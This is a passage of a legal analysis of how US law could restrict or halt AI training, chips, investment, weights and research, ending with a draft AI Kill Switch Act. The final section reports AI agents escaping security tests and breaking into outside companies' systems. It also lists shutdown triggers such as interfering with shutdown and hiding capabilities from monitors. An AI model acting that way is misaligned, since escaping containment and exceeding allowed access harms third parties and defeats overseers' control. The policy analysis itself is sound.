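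The government would rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). In 1982 an undercover deputy sheriff saw sexual acts and solicitation for prostitution in an adult bookshop, and reported that its managers knew about them. State law allowed a court to close a building used this way for a year. New York's highest court refused to allow the closure, reasoning that an order against the illegal acts alone would stop them without stopping the sale of books. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that the *O'Brien* test was irrelevant because the sexual acts expressed nothing.

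In *Arcara*, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a penalty needs First Amendment review only when the government is responding to conduct with a significant expressive element, or when a law about nonexpressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota's tax did. O'Connor warned in a concurrence that under a looser rule, even arresting a newscaster for a traffic violation would require a First Amendment analysis.

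A cap on training differs from closing the bookshop in two respects. The prostitution had nothing to do with the books, whereas training is how a lab makes its product. The shopkeeper could also sell the same books at another address, but a nationwide cap would stop a lab from training a larger model anywhere in the country. *Arcara* would fit better if officials shut one computing cluster because of something that happened there, such as an agent in training breaking into another company's network. Burger and O'Connor both allowed for the possibility of pretext, so if officials closed one lab's cluster for faults they tolerated elsewhere, the lab could argue that they were really punishing its views.

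Even if a judge treats the computation itself as conduct, *Minneapolis Star* gives labs their best chance of making the government justify a cap that applies only to them.

### Chips, cloud computing and the aim of stopping a release

Chips are easier to restrict than training. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) places hardware outside the First Amendment, and a processor is plainly not "information". When an American company orders chips from Taiwan, the foreign seller has an interest in them until the sale is complete. The president could therefore probably block the import, if doing so dealt with the declared threat. The order would not cover chips a lab had already bought and installed, so its effects would build up slowly.

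Whether a halt order could lawfully cover cloud computing depends on who is renting it. A foreign developer's contract with an American provider clearly involves a foreign interest, but an American lab's contract usually doesn't, so the second clause would face the same problem as the first.

LawAI discusses the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that does not require a foreign interest. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence. Officials could try to reserve AI chips for companies that meet licensing requirements, or order companies that don't to put different work ahead of dangerous models. IEEPA's exception would not apply. But LawAI considers this a more aggressive use of the act than any before, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The power also depends on Congress renewing the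 act, whose 2019 extension ran only to September 2025.

Officials might cut off a lab's computing power to stop a release. Suppose a lab announces that it will publish its next model's weights. The president's lawyers doubt that IEEPA allows a ban on publication, so the president forbids cloud providers to supply the computers the lab needs to finish training. IEEPA's exception for informational materials bars even indirect regulation of information exports, and in 2020 two judges applied it to restrictions on companies that hosted TikTok.

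The lab's argument would be strongest under Judge Nichols's test, which looks at the government's goals. If officials wrote in an internal memo that the order was meant to keep the model's knowledge from foreigners, the lab could argue that the order indirectly regulated information. It would still have to show that weights are information, and the government would reply that there was nothing to export yet. The lab would have a harder case under Judge Beetlestone's test, which looks at effects, because a computing ban would stop work on a file that the lab might never finish or publish, whereas the TikTok ban would have interrupted an existing exchange of videos.

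The lab would have a stronger legal case once training ended. If the government then cut off the servers that store the weights or run the model for foreign users, its order would closely resemble the ban on hosting TikTok. Cloud contracts often cover both training and running a model, so careful officials would restrict only the training.

### Foreign investors, staff and customers

Foreign investment is the best fit for IEEPA. The foreign interest is obvious, money and shares are not informational materials, and a ban on buying shares would rarely raise a free-speech question. A lab that relied on foreign capital might have to shrink or postpone its next training run, and the government would not have to defend a ban on training. However, the lab could look for American money instead.

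OFAC counts both foreign employees' contracts and the services they provide as property, so an order could bar them from working on a model while their American colleagues continued. But foreigners who live in the United States have speech rights, and the rulings on the International Criminal Court show that a ban on services can become a ban on speech when the service consists of advice. A researcher who mostly writes papers and advises colleagues would therefore have a better free-speech claim than an engineer who keeps the computing cluster running, whose claim would be weak.

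For customers abroad, the third and fourth clauses have the same effect, because a ban on doing business with them ends their API access. Their contracts provide the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. If the exception doesn't apply because of OFAC's "fully created" rule, the company's main remaining argument is that the model's answers are the company's own speech.

### Can the president block weights that nobody controls?

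The fifth clause bars labs from publishing weights. To use IEEPA against a model that is already public, the government would have to deal with the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Tornado Cash case.

In 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with the service's programs, and six users sued. The programs run on Ethereum, a public network that stores software as well as payment records. In 2020, more than 1,100 people had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' power to change or delete at least twenty of the programs.

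Judge Don Willett began with the word "property", which IEEPA doesn't define. He held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using these programs, and North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money through them after the sanctions took effect.

The Treasury argued that the programs were contracts or services, which OFAC defines as property. Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that these transactions had no second party. The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. Willett also said that a service consists of human effort, so a program that runs by itself is a tool for providing a service rather than a service.

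An AI company might use that last point to argue that a chatbot's automatic answers are not a service either. The argument would probably fail, because the company is like the vending machine's owner in Willett's analogy. It runs the servers, bills the customers and can close their accounts.

Developers of open weights cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Levy's commentary *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concludes that the ruling in that case prevents the government from using IEEPA to ban Bitcoin, because no one controls the network or can exclude anyone from it. A developer could make the same argument about a model that thousands of people have copied.

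The comparison is only partly right. Tornado Cash's programs sit at fixed addresses on a network, and nobody can delete them. A model spreads as separate files, and whoever holds a copy can alter it, erase it or refuse to share it. Each copy can therefore be owned, even if nobody controls the model as a whole. Willett also accepted that copyrights are property. A developer that publishes weights under a restrictive licence, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, claims such rights, though courts have not settled whether copyright protects numbers that a program produced.

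*Van Loon* would help a challenger most if OFAC listed a released model as blocked property, as it did with the Tornado Cash programs, and less if the government ordered an American hosting company to delete its copy. For a deletion order, officials would need to show a foreign interest in that copy, which would be hard for an American model on an American server.

IEEPA gives the president little power over an American lab's own weights at any stage. Before release, the weights are property because the lab can exclude everyone else from the file, but no foreigner has an interest in them. After release, foreigners have their own copies, which an order to the lab would not reach.

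In rejecting the Treasury's broad reading of "any other property", Willett wrote in the opinion that putting "any" before a word does not change the word's meaning. That could hurt AI companies, because government lawyers could make the same argument against a lab that relies on the words "any information". The lab would first have to show that weights are information in the ordinary sense.

*Van Loon* binds federal trial judges only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A lab with a data centre in Texas might be able to sue there, but the decision would not help its free-speech case, because the six users who sued had dropped their First Amendment claim on appeal.

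### Research papers

The sixth clause would almost certainly fail, because the exception plainly protects a finished paper. If all its authors are American, the government would also struggle to find a foreign interest.

The First Amendment is an even greater obstacle. Mark and Scher call government classification of AI research a classic prior restraint and apply the strict test Justice Stewart used in the Pentagon Papers case. They think courts might protect commercial research somewhat less than academic research, but they expect courts to protect both.

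Researchers can choose to keep results secret. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues held back several papers on nuclear physics. Mark and Scher recount that one of the unpublished findings was that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water, which they never got enough of. Officials may ask AI labs to do the same as Szilard's group, but if they back the request with threats, a court could treat it as a ban.

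### How the targets compare

Assuming that the president relies on IEEPA alone, the main targets differ as follows.

| Target | Foreign interest | Informational-materials exception | First Amendment risk for the government | Overall exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by an American lab for itself | Usually missing | Hardly applies | Low to moderate | Low |
| Training that foreigners commission or run | Clear | Hardly applies | Low | High |
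| Imported chips | Clear until the sale is complete | Does not apply | Low | High |
| American cloud computing for American labs | Usually missing | Might apply if the aim is to stop a release | Low to moderate | Low |
| Foreign investment | Clear | Does not apply | Low | Very high |
| Foreign staff | Clear | Rarely applies | Moderate, higher for advice and research | Fairly high |
| API access abroad | Clear | Disputed, but OFAC's rule favours the government | Moderate | Fairly high |
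| Publishing an American model's weights | Doubtful | Applies if weights are information | Moderate | Fairly low |
| Publishing research | Usually missing | Clearly applies | Very high | Very low |

Training and domestic cloud computing are not much like speech, but they are also the parts of AI work with the fewest foreign ties, where IEEPA is weakest. IEEPA is stronger at the border, but much of what AI companies send across it is text or software that may count as information. An order targeting foreign money or imported chips would avoid both problems.

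A cautious president would therefore start with money and chips. The effect on each lab would depend on how much it relied on either. A lab with American investors and a large stock of chips could keep training for a long time.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

Congress could remove IEEPA's limits by passing a separate law. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would let homeland security officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

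The sponsor's draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A company would fall under the act if it offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

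- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

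The department would not need a declared emergency or a foreign interest, so it could shut down an American model with only American users. IEEPA's informational-materials exception would not apply.

The act would cover only systems that a company already offers to others, so it would not give officials a general power over training. A new model in training would fall outside it, and so would a model that a lab keeps for its own use. Under the draft, an order "may include" the listed steps, which leaves officials some room to argue for others. But a court would probably want clearer wording before letting them stop work on a different, unreleased model.

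The act would also do little about open weights. It applies to companies that provide access through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and a company cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The department would revise the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make weights available, so it might try to extend the rules to open models later.

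Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the OpenAI breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that prompted it. Officials could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped, since the draft defines "red-teaming", one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. They would still have to explain how an unreleased model was one that OpenAI offered to others. An August article from Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), describes three more incidents, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside companies during security evaluations. The bill's exclusion for testing might apply to those incidents too.

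The First Amendment would limit the act, but most orders under it would be easier to defend than an order based on what a model tells people. If the department shut down a model for breaking into a hospital's network, the order would be a response to conduct rather than expression, as in *Arcara*.

Some of the draft's wording could reach further. A chatbot that keeps expressing political opinions its developer did not intend might count as pursuing an unintended goal, and an official who disliked the opinions could use that as a reason to act. After an incident, the department could also have a company suspend accounts suspected of breaking its terms of service, which often forbid lawful speech. The draft requires any order to be proportionate to the incident, so a court could overturn an abusive order without striking down the whole act.

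Companies would have to obey an order before challenging it, and defying it could cost them up to $20 million a day. They would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and if it did not answer within five days, the order would stand. They could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft gives this right of appeal only to the company, so a customer in Legion LegalTech's position would need another way to challenge the order in court.

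By October 19, 12 House members, two of them Republicans, had joined Lieu as cosponsors, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on November 18, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before its session ends. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. If it does not pass before the new members take office in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
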